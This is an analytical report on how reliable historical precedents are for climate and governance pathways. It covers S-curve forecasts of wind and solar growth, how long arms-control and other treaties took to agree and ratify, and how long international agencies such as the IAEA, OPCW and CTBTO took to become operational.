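Two hypothetical technologies show why the ceiling is hard to estimate. Both have a growth constant of 0.3 and supply 1% of electricity in year 0, but one levels off at 20% and the other at 60%.

| Year | Share with a ceiling of 20% | Share with a ceiling of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.23% | 0.23% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 10.3% | 15.2% |
| 20 | 19.1% | 52.3% |

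The curves are practically identical up to year 0, and even in year 5 calm or cloudy weather could hide the difference. An analyst can tell them apart only once the first technology nears its turning point, at 10%. By then, much of the growth the forecast was supposed to predict has already happened.

*A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis, shows that standard fitting methods underestimate the ceiling on average, and that this bias can persist even after 30% of the curve is visible. The estimates also vary widely, so a single fit may still be far too high.

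A logistic curve has only one inflection point, so a curve fitted during a lull misses any later growth set off by a new policy, however much data is used to fit it. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, therefore recommends treating S-curves as patterns observed in data rather than causal laws of technological growth.

Cherp, Jewell and their co-authors have since revised their view. *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice between continued acceleration and imminent slowdown a "false binary". In its national data, acceleration is brief and ends when a technology supplies about 3% of electricity. Growth is then steady, but slower than at its first peak.

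### The limits of 2021 against later growth

The same article allows a rough check on the peak rates that Cherp and colleagues published in 2021. The table gives both sets of results in percentage points of electricity supply a year.

| | Peak growth, 2021 study: typical (middle half) | Steady growth, 2026 study: typical (middle half) |
|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 0.8 (0.6–1.1) | about 0.7 (0.4–1.5) |
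| Solar | 0.6 (0.4–0.9) | about 0.7 (0.3–1.9) |

The typical country's solar growth rate has hardly changed, but the highest rates have risen a great deal. In 2021, the fastest solar growth on record was Chile's, at 1.8 points a year. In the newer study, a quarter of countries average at least 1.9. Chile's figure is a peak, while the newer figures are averages over the steady phase. An average should be lower than a peak, so the comparison probably understates the rise. The choice of countries could exaggerate it, because small countries reach higher rates.

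Large systems have also sped up, at least with solar power. The 1.5°C path in the article on probabilistic projections would require every major region to add more than 2.7 points of solar power a year, 2 to 4 times its previous record. This implies that the fastest region has already added about 1.3 points in a year, more than the 1.1 that large countries rarely exceeded in the 2021 study. For wind, the same kind of calculation puts the records of East Asia and North America at 1.0 to 1.3 points, still below that study's corresponding figure of 1.5.

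The world is still far from growth of 1.3 points a year for wind power and 1.4 for solar power, the rates that half of the 1.5°C scenarios exceed. Between take-off and 2023, wind gained an average of 0.3 points a year worldwide and solar gained 0.4, although growth was faster in recent years. Nobody can yet say whether the world will reach the higher rates, because growth could peak decades from now.

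Some national and regional speeds that looked extreme in 2021 have since occurred, but the global speeds have not. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues conclude from their backward tests that peak growth in front-runner countries is a reliable upper bound for the world. That supports judging global pathways against national records, though these need updating because front-runners keep breaking them.

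### Thirteen thousand simulated worlds

In their article on probabilistic projections, Jakhmola and colleagues try to forecast world growth without first guessing the ceiling. Their model, PROLONG, infers the world's growth constant k and maximum growth rate G from the countries that started early. Since history provides only one world to learn from, they invented others:

1. For each technology, they simulated 13,000 worlds of 150 countries, with sizes like those of real countries. Each country takes off in its own year and follows either a logistic curve or a *bilogistic* one, which has two bursts of growth. Random variation makes the curves look more like real data.
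2. They cut off the data at several dates and fitted logistic curves to the part of each country's history that remained. From countries past their steepest point, they recorded the median and spread of k and G, the number of such countries and their share of the world market.
3. They trained *random forests* on these records. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. The forests learned which values of k and G for the whole world tend to go with which early national patterns, and they give a range of outcomes with probabilities.
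4. They entered the real national data and drew the world's curve onwards from its current share.

The model was checked with a *hindcast*, a forecast for a period whose outcome is already known. It was run on data that stopped in 2015, and the result was compared with what had happened by 2023.

| Share of world electricity in 2023 | Onshore wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 7% | 5.3% |
| PROLONG, median (middle half of outcomes) | 7.8% (7.1–8.8%) | 4.8% (3.6–6.3%) |
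| Exponential curve | 13% | 12% |
| Logistic curve | 5% | 1.5% |

Continuing the exponential trend would have given roughly twice the true figures, and the logistic curve would have predicted less than a third of the actual solar power. PROLONG's predictions were much closer for both wind and solar. The actual wind share was just below PROLONG's middle range, which is consistent with the forecast because half of all outcomes should fall outside such a range.

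Jakhmola told Chalmers that the model "correctly predicts what has happened since then", but the test was easier than this suggests because the researchers did not choose the model blind to the outcome. For each technology, they tried versions trained on single bursts, double bursts and a mixture, and kept whichever did best in hindcasts. A very simple rule, taking the geometric mean of the exponential and logistic results, also does fairly well. It gives 8.1% for wind and 4.2% for solar, though nobody would have had a good reason to pick it in 2015.

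Results for other technologies make luck a less likely explanation. Jakhmola and colleagues repeated the exercise for nuclear power, combined-cycle gas turbines (efficient gas power plants that reuse their waste heat) and mobile phones. They chose nuclear and gas plants as complex technologies that depend on policy, and phones as a simple one that spreads through the market. PROLONG had smaller errors and less bias than the simpler methods for all three, especially in the early and middle stages of growth.

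The researchers measured accuracy with the symmetric percentage error, which compares the size of a miss with the average of the forecast and the actual value. For forecasts 1 to 30 years ahead, PROLONG's error was typically below 0.5, while the simple curves' errors often exceeded 1. On the usual definition, an error of 0.5 means a forecast was 67% too high or 40% too low, and an error of 1 means it was wrong by a factor of three. PROLONG is therefore accurate enough to identify a pathway that needs three times the likely growth, but not one that needs only 20% more.

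All five technologies eventually spread widely, so the hindcasts don't test how well PROLONG predicts the path of a technology that takes off in a few countries and then fades everywhere.

### What the model projects

Meeting the tripling pledge that governments made at COP28, the United Nations climate conference, would mean getting about 16% of electricity from onshore wind and 19% from solar in 2030. PROLONG's medians are 13.4% for onshore wind and 12.3% for solar. Its 95th percentiles, which only one outcome in twenty exceeds, are 16.7% for onshore wind and 18.1% for solar. Jewell told Chalmers that the tripling is possible but "would require everything to go extremely well in all countries". Because the model treats wind and solar separately, it gives no probability that both will reach their shares.

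Solar power's actual growth will soon test this projection. The IEA long underestimated solar power, but in its current scenario based on governments' stated policies, solar grows faster than in three-quarters of PROLONG's outcomes. If that scenario proves accurate, PROLONG's method, which is based on national history, will also have underestimated solar power.

The figures for 2050 are less reliable. In the median projection, solar power gains about 7 percentage points in the 2030s but only 1 in the 2040s, because the curve is approaching a ceiling of 21%. PROLONG calculates this ceiling from the other two parameters, as L = 4G/k, and Jakhmola and colleagues warn against treating it as a firm estimate. Such slow growth in the 2040s also fits poorly with their finding that steady growth lasts a long time.

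Long-range forecasts depend heavily on the method. Wagenvoort drew on 120 growth histories from several centuries and found that growth typically follows a lopsided S-curve, not the symmetrical logistic one. His median forecast for solar power in 2050 is 80,000 terawatt-hours a year, comparable to all the useful energy the world consumes today. His 90% range runs from 13,000 to 470,000 terawatt-hours, so it excludes very little. In PROLONG's median forecast, solar supplies only a fifth of electricity. Wagenvoort's forecast for wind, however, is lower than many climate scenarios. Both methods did well when tested on the past but disagree widely about solar, so such tests cannot settle what will happen three decades ahead.

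### Does the past still apply?

Way and colleagues report that no earlier energy technology combined exponentially falling costs with exponentially rising use, as solar, wind and batteries have. This supports the critics who expect the future to differ from the past. Nuclear power once grew about as fast, but its costs did not fall in the same way. If this combination is new, the growth of older technologies may be of little use for predicting the growth of solar power.

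The hindcasts test Jewell and Cherp's reply that policy, falling costs and imitation shaped past rates too. After 2015, solar power kept getting cheaper, the Paris Agreement entered into force, and latecomers could copy two decades of German and Danish experience. Even so, projections from earlier national growth were only slightly low for solar and slightly high for wind, and the errors nearly cancelled out across many starting years and horizons. The projections would have been far too low if these forces had made growth much faster than in the past.

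Falling costs may have changed so little because cheaper panels do not remove barriers such as a full grid or local opposition. In their 2026 review, *Policy-driven growth of technologies to accelerate climate action*, Jewell, Cherp and their co-authors report that supporting policies do not necessarily become smaller or simpler as technologies mature. In the steady phase, governments have to deal with such barriers instead of making the technology viable.

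The reply works better for typical countries than for the fastest ones, whose solar growth has clearly exceeded the 2021 range. It also covers only forces already at work when the data were collected. Jakhmola and colleagues acknowledge that a model based on past trends cannot capture a sudden break, such as a geopolitical upheaval.

### Changes with enough history to test

The evidence is strongest for technologies that have taken off in many countries, when the analyst measures growth as a share of the market and looks roughly five to twenty years ahead. Jakhmola and colleagues consider industry forecasts based on individual projects more accurate over shorter periods. Over longer periods, the result depends mostly on the ceiling, which is unknown. Technologies that depend on policy can still be tested, since PROLONG did better than simple curves for nuclear power, which depended heavily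 on policy.

A technology that has not yet taken off is much less suited to this kind of test, and PROLONG leaves out all data from before take-off. Failure rates, such as those Kazlou and colleagues calculated for carbon capture, are more useful for such technologies, although they too come from a small number of projects. Wright's law can help predict a technology's cost if the technology has a record of getting cheaper and the pathway states how much of it the world will build.

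The successful hindcasts all concern things that people build or buy in large numbers, so thousands of separate decisions add up to a fairly smooth curve. Treaties and new agencies each depend on a few decisions, and their historical record consists of durations, such as the years from the start of talks to entry into force.

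## How long treaties have taken

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, took ten days, nearly five years or more than eight years to negotiate, depending on when the count begins. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, the Soviet Union proposed an end to testing in May 1955. Formal talks with the United States and Britain opened in October 1958. The three governments met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and had a text by 25 July, because years of discussion had already removed most of their disagreements. A planner who used the ten days as a precedent would leave out those years.

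### Six dates

A treaty's history contains at least six dates that a pathway might refer to:

1. The *first proposal*, when a government or a campaign publicly asks for the treaty.
2. The *mandate*, when states authorise some body to negotiate it.
3. The *agreed text*.
4. *Signature*, by which states declare that they intend to join. Most are not yet bound.
5. *Entry into force*, when enough states have ratified (formally consented to be bound, usually after a vote in parliament) for the treaty to become binding on them.
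6. *Ratification by the states that matter*, such as those that own the weapons in question.

Even the mandate can have more than one date. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Committee on Disarmament (1980) set up a working group only to define "issues to be dealt with in the negotiation". Its successor was given the task of drafting the treaty in 1984, according to a fact sheet from the OPCW (2020), which now enforces the convention. The negotiators finished in September 1992, twelve and a half years after the first mandate and about eight after the second. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, counts twelve years. An earlier start is also defensible, since UNIDIR's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023) lists talks between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1976 to 1980, and India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention traces the idea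 of routine and challenge inspections to a working group of those two countries.

The gap between negotiating time and total time is widest for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which also covers underground tests. Negotiations took two years and eight months, from January 1994 to September 1996. But the Acronym Institute counts 23 years of discussion before that, and the Soviet proposal of 1955 came 41 years before the final text.

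The years before governments get a mandate to negotiate are often the longest part of making a treaty, so the time from formal talks to agreed text is a fair comparison only for a plan that starts with governments already negotiating.

### Ten treaties, stage by stage

The table gives the main dates for ten treaties. The dates in the first column are the most debatable, because somebody has nearly always suggested a treaty earlier. For the Paris Agreement, for example, the column gives 2007, when governments decided to seek a new climate deal. That decision led to the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009, after which governments tried again.

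| Treaty | First proposal | Formal talks | Agreed text | Open for signature | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban | May 1955 | Oct 1958 | Jul 1963 | Aug 1963 | Oct 1963 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1958 | Aug 1965 | Jun 1968 | Jul 1968 | Mar 1970 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968 | Jul 1969 | Dec 1971 | Apr 1972 | Mar 1975 |
| INF (American and Soviet medium-range missiles) | Dec 1979 | Nov 1981 | Dec 1987 | Dec 1987 | Jun 1988 |
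| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1972 | Mar 1980 | Sep 1992 | Jan 1993 | Apr 1997 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | May 1955 | Jan 1994 | Sep 1996 | Sep 1996 | no |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | 1983 | Dec 1986 | Sep 1987 | Sep 1987 | Jan 1989 |
| Ottawa treaty (landmines) | 1992 | Oct 1996 | Sep 1997 | Dec 1997 | Mar 1999 |
| Paris Agreement | 2007 | Dec 2011 | Dec 2015 | Apr 2016 | Nov 2016 |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | 2019 | Sep 2022 | May 2024 | Sep 2024 | no |

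From these dates follow the durations below, in years. A plus sign marks a stage that was still unfinished in October 2026.

| Treaty | Talks to text | Text to force | Parties | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban | 4.7 | 0.2 | about 125 | no |
| NPT | 2.8 | 1.7 | 191 | yes, by an existing agency |
| Biological Weapons | 2.4 | 3.3 | nearly 190 | no |
| INF | 6.0 | 0.5 | 2, until 2019 | yes, of each other |
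| Chemical Weapons | 12.5 | 4.7 | 193 | yes, by a new agency |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | 2.6 | 30+ | not in force | yes, once in force |
| Montreal Protocol | 0.8 | 1.3 | 198 | no, national reports |
| Ottawa treaty | 1.0 | 1.4 | about 160 | no routine ones |
| Paris Agreement | 4.0 | 0.9 | about 195 | no, reports and reviews |
| AI convention | 1.7 | 2.4+ | not in force | no, national reports |

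The median time from formal talks to agreed text is 2.7 years. This understates how long negotiations take, because the table includes only treaties that reached an agreed text.

### When a treaty starts to count

How long an agreed treaty text takes to enter into force depends heavily on the conditions its negotiators set for entry. The Partial Test Ban needed ratification only by its three original parties, and it took effect 66 days after they signed. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications, followed by a 180-day wait. About 130 countries signed it within days of its opening, but the 65th ratification came at the end of October 1996, nearly four years later.

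The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty needs ratification by 44 named states to enter into force. UNODA's *History of the Treaty* lists 35 that have ratified and nine that have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The chemical convention required ratification by any 65 states. Under that rule, the test ban would have entered into force long ago, since far more than 65 states have ratified it. India objected to the 44-state requirement during the talks and blocked consensus on the text. Australia then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote.

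A treaty can affect behaviour before it is binding. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) points out that every state that signed the test ban is complying with it. Signature may be the date that matters for a pathway that needs nuclear tests to stop, but one that needs inspectors with a legal right to enter a test site has to wait for entry into force.

A treaty can also be in force without the countries whose participation matters most. The NPT took effect in 1970 with 43 parties, including three of the five recognised nuclear powers. The other two, France and China, joined in 1992. Argentina, which had a substantial nuclear programme, joined in February 1995, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Argentina had signed the Partial Test Ban in August 1963 and ratified it 23 years later, according to the UK government's *Treaty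 banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. France and China never signed that treaty and went on testing in the atmosphere for years.

The Chemical Weapons Convention nearly took effect without the United States. It reached the US Senate in November 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but senators approved it only in April 1997, days before it took effect. Russia, which held the largest stockpile, ratified it that November. If a pathway depends on particular countries, the relevant date is therefore when the last of them ratified. General lists of treaty dates don't include this, so an analyst has to look it up state by state.

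### What the fast treaties have in common

The usual explanations for a fast treaty are few parties, earlier talks, a simple ban and little verification. The ten cases support some of these better than others.

Having more parties does not necessarily make a treaty slower to negotiate. INF had two parties and took six years, including more than a year when the Soviet side walked out. The Ottawa treaty attracted over 120 signatures within 14 months of Canada's invitation because governments that opposed a ban, including the United States, Russia and China, stayed away. Paris included nearly every country but let each set its own target. A large group can evidently agree quickly if it leaves out unwilling governments or asks for little that they would refuse.

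All the fast cases followed earlier talks. Montreal's nine months of negotiation came after a 1985 framework convention and several years of work on controlling the same chemicals. Canada launched the Ottawa process after existing disarmament talks had failed to produce a landmine ban, so most of the arguments were familiar. The NPT moved quickly at the end. According to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*, the United States and the Soviet Union tabled identical drafts in August 1967. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty less than ten months later, almost ten years after Ireland had introduced the first UN resolution on the subject.

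The test bans provide the strongest evidence on verification, because the same governments negotiated over the same weapons with and without verification. In 1958, a conference of experts designed a system to monitor all nuclear tests. It would have had 170 to 180 control posts on land, 10 on ships, regular flights and inspections on the ground. The negotiators then argued for years about who would staff the posts, who could veto an inspection and how many inspections to allow. The Soviet Union would accept three a year on its territory, and the United States wanted at least seven. Meanwhile, American underground tests showed that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought.

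The three governments never settled these questions. They dropped underground tests from the treaty and banned the rest, which each side could already detect with its own equipment. Removing the inspections made a quick agreement possible but was not enough to produce one, since the Soviet Union had rejected a similar offer a year earlier. It took another 33 years to agree on a text that banned underground tests.

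The treaties on biological and chemical weapons also suggest that verification slows negotiation. Governments at first discussed the two kinds of weapons together, then separated them. OPCW contrasts the quick biological treaty, which has no system for checking compliance, with the much slower chemical one. Armies also valued chemical weapons more, so verification cannot explain the whole difference. EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* attributes faster progress in the late 1980s partly to the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq War.

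Of the four treaties in the table that include inspections, the NPT took the least time, about four and a half years from formal talks to entry into force. It relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had existed since 1957. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which had to create its own inspectorate, took 17 years.

### The Council of Europe convention on AI

The most recent treaty in the table is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the Council calls the first legally binding international treaty on the subject. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. The treaty requires parties to make their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is a simple case for comparison because it includes no inspections, but its ratification has still lagged far behind its drafting.

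In 2019, a committee began studying the idea of a Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence. Negotiations opened in September 2022, according to eucrim's *Spotlight Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, and Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* reports that the drafters finished in March 2024. Eighteen months of negotiation was quick for a text that 46 member states, the EU and 11 other countries helped to write.

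The convention's content made it easier to complete quickly. It does not apply to national defence and largely leaves out research and development, and parties may exempt activities that protect their national security. They can apply its rules to private companies directly or address the risks from companies by other measures. Each party reports to a conference of the parties and must submit its first report within two years of joining.

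Ratification has been slower. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 20 states and the EU as signatories in October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but not China. Only the EU has ratified, on 15 May 2026. Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states, and the treaty would take effect about three months later.

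Six of the eight treaties in the table that entered into force did so within this much time after their texts were agreed. The delay is not yet unusual, since the biological and chemical conventions took longer, but it is already long for a treaty that needs only five ratifications. The 18 months of drafting cannot be treated as typical in a pathway that depends on a stricter AI treaty, with limits on research or military use.

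### What trade agreements add

Trade agreements are numerous enough for statistical analysis. In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, Moser and Rose collected 88 regional agreements from 1988 to 2009 and searched news archives for the dates when governments announced talks and when they announced a deal. The average time between the two was 28 months. They do not give a median, but their chart shows that durations varied widely and a few negotiations lasted many years.

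The best available figures for a median come from Apollo Academy's *It takes on average 18 months to sign a trade deal* (2025), an investment firm's chart of American trade agreements based on Peterson Institute data. The agreements took a mean of 18 months from launch to signature and 45 months from launch to implementation. The medians, calculated from the individual figures on the chart, are 18 and 37 months. The mean time to implementation is higher than the median because two agreements took eight years or more. In a typical case, reaching signature took less than half the total time, as it did for several of the arms treaties. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* analyses negotiation and ratification as separate stages.

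Moser and Rose also estimated what makes talks longer, using a Cox proportional hazards model. The *hazard* is the chance that talks which are still going on will finish in the next short interval. The model is

h(t) = h0(t) × exp(β1x1 + β2x2 + …)

where h0 is a baseline that changes with time, each x is a feature of the negotiation, and each β measures that feature's effect. A negative β means slower talks.

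For the logarithm of the number of parties, β is −0.642, so doubling the number of parties multiplies the hazard by 2^(−0.642), or 0.64. For talks between countries in different regions, β is −0.687, which halves the hazard. Doubling the parties and negotiating across regions would together cut the chance of finishing in any given month to about a third. If that chance were constant over time, the talks would last about three times as long on average.

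Richer countries and those more open to trade finished negotiating sooner. Population and differences in income had no measurable effect. Moser and Rose were surprised to find that how much the partners already traded with one another had no measurable effect either.

They were pessimistic about worldwide trade talks because these have become longer as more countries have taken part. The first round, in 1947, had 23 participants and took six months, while the Uruguay Round had 123 and took 91 months. The relationship is looser than they suggest. A round with 38 participants took seven months in 1950–1951, but two later rounds with 26 took 16 and 22 months. Later rounds also covered harder subjects than tariffs, so the number of countries is only one possible cause.

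Sources also date negotiations differently. *Why do trade negotiations take so long*, Moser and Rose's VoxEU summary of their paper, includes an older table that puts the Dillon Round of the early 1960s at 10 months, while the paper puts it at 22. An analyst who mixed the two sources could mistake a change of definition for a trend.

### Counting talks that have not finished

Moser and Rose's sample includes only signed agreements, so a negotiation that began in 2007 and was still unfinished in 2009 is missing. Their average of 28 months therefore probably understates how long a new negotiation will last. The data behind VoxEU's *The suspense of trade agreements* have the same gap, because they cover only agreements that came into force between 1988 and 2014.

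An unfinished negotiation is a *censored case*, meaning that its length so far is known but its final length is not. The *Kaplan–Meier estimator*, a standard method from medical statistics, uses this partial information. At each duration when one or more negotiations finished, the analyst divides the number that finished (d) by the number still running just before that point (n). The estimated share of negotiations still unfinished after time t is the product of the factors (1 − d/n) for all such durations up to t.

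Take five invented negotiations. Three finished after 2, 3 and 6 years, and two are unfinished after 5 and 10 years.

| Year | Still running just before | Finishing | Share unfinished afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 × 3/4 = 0.60 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.60 × 1/2 = 0.30 |

The unfinished case of 5 years counts as running in years 2 and 3, then drops out after year 5 because its later course is unknown. The share still running falls below one half in year 6, so the median is 6 years. Leaving out the unfinished talks would leave durations of 2, 3 and 6 years, with a median of 3. Treating them as if they had finished on the day of the count would give a median of 5. A four-year plan therefore looks comfortable if the unfinished talks are left out, and optimistic under either of the other two methods.

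The method assumes that talks which drop out of the count have the same prospects as others that have lasted as long. That is reasonable for a young negotiation like the AI convention's ratification, but wrong for talks that governments have abandoned. If the 5-year case had collapsed, it should stay in the count permanently as unfinished. Three talks would then count as open just before year 6, and the share without a treaty afterwards would be 0.40 instead of 0.30.

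### Talks that never produced a treaty

The best-known case is the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in June 1946. An international authority would control all dangerous uses of atomic energy, inspect every country and punish violations, with no state able to veto the penalty. The United States would give up its bombs once the system worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The UN commission on the plan approved its main points at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further without Soviet consent. The talks had petered out by 1949.

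Negotiations on a ban on producing fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs, got stuck at an earlier stage. The General Assembly called for such a treaty in 1993, and the Conference on Disarmament agreed a negotiating mandate in March 1995. The conference has since negotiated for only a few weeks, in 1998, which suggests that a mandate is weak evidence that talks will follow. It works by consensus, so any one country can block talks, and Pakistan has long objected that a ban on future production would lock in India's larger stocks.

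Governments also tried to save time by amending an existing treaty. In January 1991, the parties to the Partial Test Ban met to consider extending it to underground tests. According to a United Nations paper, they could not even agree on a procedure. An amendment needed the consent of all three original parties, and the United States had made clear that it would block one. In trade, the Doha Round has still not produced an overall agreement nearly 25 years after its launch.

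The ten treaties, the Baruch Plan and the fissile material ban together give twelve cases for a rough estimate. Time is measured from the start of formal talks to entry into force, but the fissile material ban is measured from its mandate and the Baruch Plan from its presentation. The Baruch Plan stays in the count permanently as a case without a treaty in force. The median for the eight treaties that entered into force is 4.9 years. With the other four cases included, the Kaplan–Meier median is 5.7 years, and about 28% of cases still have no treaty in force after 17 years.

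The second figure is safer for planning, but it is probably still too low, because these twelve treaties are famous and proposals that nobody took up seldom become famous. The estimate also mixes treaties with very different requirements. A pathway that allows three years from the opening of talks to entry into force has two precedents among the twelve, the Montreal Protocol and the Ottawa treaty. Neither had routine inspections, and the Ottawa treaty went ahead without the largest military powers. If the pathway needs inspections and the consent of rival powers, its closest precedents are the NPT, which took four and a half years, INF, which took six and a half, the chemical convention, which took 17, and the comprehensive test ban, which has still not entered into force.

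## How long agencies and inspection regimes take to become operational

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957 and made its first inspection in 1962. An agency is *operational* once it performs its core task, so a pathway that needs inspectors at work by a certain year has to allow for the time between founding and first inspection. For the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, that gap was about five weeks, because governments had spent four years preparing for its launch.

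### The IAEA: from a speech to an inspection

President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. Fischer, who helped negotiate the agency's statute, describes what followed in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. Eighty-one nations approved the statute in October 1956, and the IAEA held its first General Conference a year later. It did not yet have *safeguards*, the checks that keep civilian nuclear material and equipment from being used for weapons.

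In June 1958, India proposed that the International Atomic Energy Agency delay setting up a safeguards division. The Soviet Union backed the proposal, but the agency's board rejected it by 17 votes to 6. The division began a month later with one Canadian physicist. Japan then offered a research reactor for inspection, partly to end the deadlock, and in January 1959 the board approved rules for that reactor alone. General rules followed in January 1961, but they covered only small reactors, mostly used for research. Under further rules that June, inspectors normally had to give a week's notice and travel by routes the host government chose, and a government could reject any inspector. The first inspection, in Norway, checked the design of a research reactor that produced almost no power.

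Most of this delay came from disagreement between governments. The agency already had 424 staff in 1959, and its work sped up once the Soviet Union dropped its opposition in June 1963. By 1968 the board had extended the rules to reactors of every size and to plants that extract plutonium from used fuel or make new fuel. The number of countries with safeguards agreements rose from 11 in mid-1964 to 32 in mid-1970, an increase of about 20% a year.

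The safeguards budget grew by 29% a year between 1965 and 1970, from $354,000 to $1.27 million before adjusting for inflation. In 1970 it was still only a tenth of the agency's regular budget. Total staff grew more slowly, by 9% a year from 1959 to 1970 and by 3% a year from 1970 to 1995, when the agency employed 2,295 people.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 greatly enlarged the inspectors' task by requiring members without nuclear weapons to open nearly all their nuclear material to inspection. A committee wrote the outline of the new safeguards agreements in nine months, helped by inspectors' experience under the older rules. Applying the outline took longer. IAEA safeguards did not apply until 1978 in most of Western Europe, which had its own inspectorate, EURATOM.

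The first IAEA inspection came about eight years after Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, and rules covering a country's whole nuclear industry took 17 years. Under those rules, routine inspections covered only the places that a government had declared, and the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 raised doubts about whether such inspections were adequate.

### The OPCW: four years of preparation

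The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force on 29 April 1997, and its inspectors were at an American destruction plant in Tooele, Utah, by the first days of June. The member states approved more than 70 decisions at their first conference that May, according to Leklem's *CWC Parties Hold First Conference, OPCW Declared Fully Operational*. A Preparatory Commission, which worked from 1993 to 1997 according to OPCW's *Preparatory Commission*, had already taken most of them.

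Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention began nearly five years after its text was agreed in September 1992. The IAEA needed about as long after its founding, but preparations for the chemical convention took place while governments were ratifying it. A pathway can also save time by overlapping preparation with ratification, provided that governments agree to pay for an organisation whose treaty may never take effect.

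The OPCW also started before it had reached its full size. The Acronym Institute cited reports that estimated its 1997 budget at $50 million. The OPCW opened a training programme for inspectors in January 1998 and in July announced a sharp rise in their number.

Destroying the weapons took much longer than inspecting them. The convention gave countries ten years to destroy their stockpiles, with a possible extension of five. The United States destroyed the last declared weapons in July 2023, 26 years after entry into force. Inspectors can confirm destruction only as fast as the owners carry it out, so a plan that depends on the weapons being destroyed has to allow 26 years.

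### The test ban network: fast in the middle, slow at the end

The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, usually known as the CTBTO, has been at work for almost 30 years because the treaty is still not in force. It is building a network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The stations monitor for explosions underground, in the sea and in the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. A station is certified once it meets the technical requirements and sends reliable data.

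The commission's staff started work in March 1997 and certified the first facilities in 2000. CTBTO's *International Monitoring System station certifications in 2003* (2008) reports 83 certified facilities by the end of 2003, including 36 certified that year. The totals in CTBTO's *Annual Report 2005* (2022) imply another 41 in 2004 and 38 in 2005, and CTBTO (2007) reports 31 more in 2006. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts the total at 307 by the end of 2025.

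| Period | Facilities certified | Average per year | Share of the planned network per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2002 | 47 | 16 | 5% |
| 2003–2006 | 146 | 37 | 11% |
| 2007–2019 | 107 | 8 | 2% |
| 2020–2025 | 7 | 1 | 0.3% |

The measures used for energy technologies also work here. The network's maximum growth rate, G, was 41 facilities in a year, or about 12% of the planned total. On a symmetrical S-curve with that peak, k would be four times that share, or about 0.49, and growth from 10% to 90% would take 4.39/0.49, or about nine years. It actually took about 20, because the network didn't pass 90% until 2022. Extrapolating from the years of fastest growth would have predicted completion around 2010.

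The last stations are taking longer to build because the easier ones were built first. *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities* notes that the few remaining sites pose the hardest logistical and political problems. At the end of 2025, work on 13 stations had not started, and five more were still in contract negotiations. Many existing facilities were already nearing the end of their working lives by 2022, according to CTBTO (2023), so the commission now puts part of its effort into replacing what it built earlier. In 2025 it had 325 staff and a budget of $139 million.

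But the network was useful long before it was nearly complete. According to CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*, it has detected every nuclear test that North Korea has announced, starting with the one in October 2006. Around that time, according to Scoop's *CTBTO Vs. System To Monitor Nuclear Test Ban*, 178 facilities had been certified, just over half of the total. Certifying half the network took about nine and a half years from when staff started work, and certifying nine-tenths took about 25, so a pathway should specify how much coverage it needs.

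On-site inspections, the other half of the system, cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, so the commission can only rehearse them. It held its last full-scale exercise in 2014 and chose Namibia to host the next one in 2026.

### NASA: a new name for an old agency

National agencies can start much faster. President Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA on 29 July 1958. NASA opened on 1 October and launched the space probe Pioneer 1 ten days later.

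Almost everything NASA needed already existed when it was founded. It took over an aeronautics agency dating from 1915, with about 8,000 employees, three large laboratories and a budget of around $100 million a year. The Air Force had already begun the Pioneer project. NASA later acquired the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and the army's rocket team under Wernher von Braun, which had helped launch the first American satellite before NASA existed.

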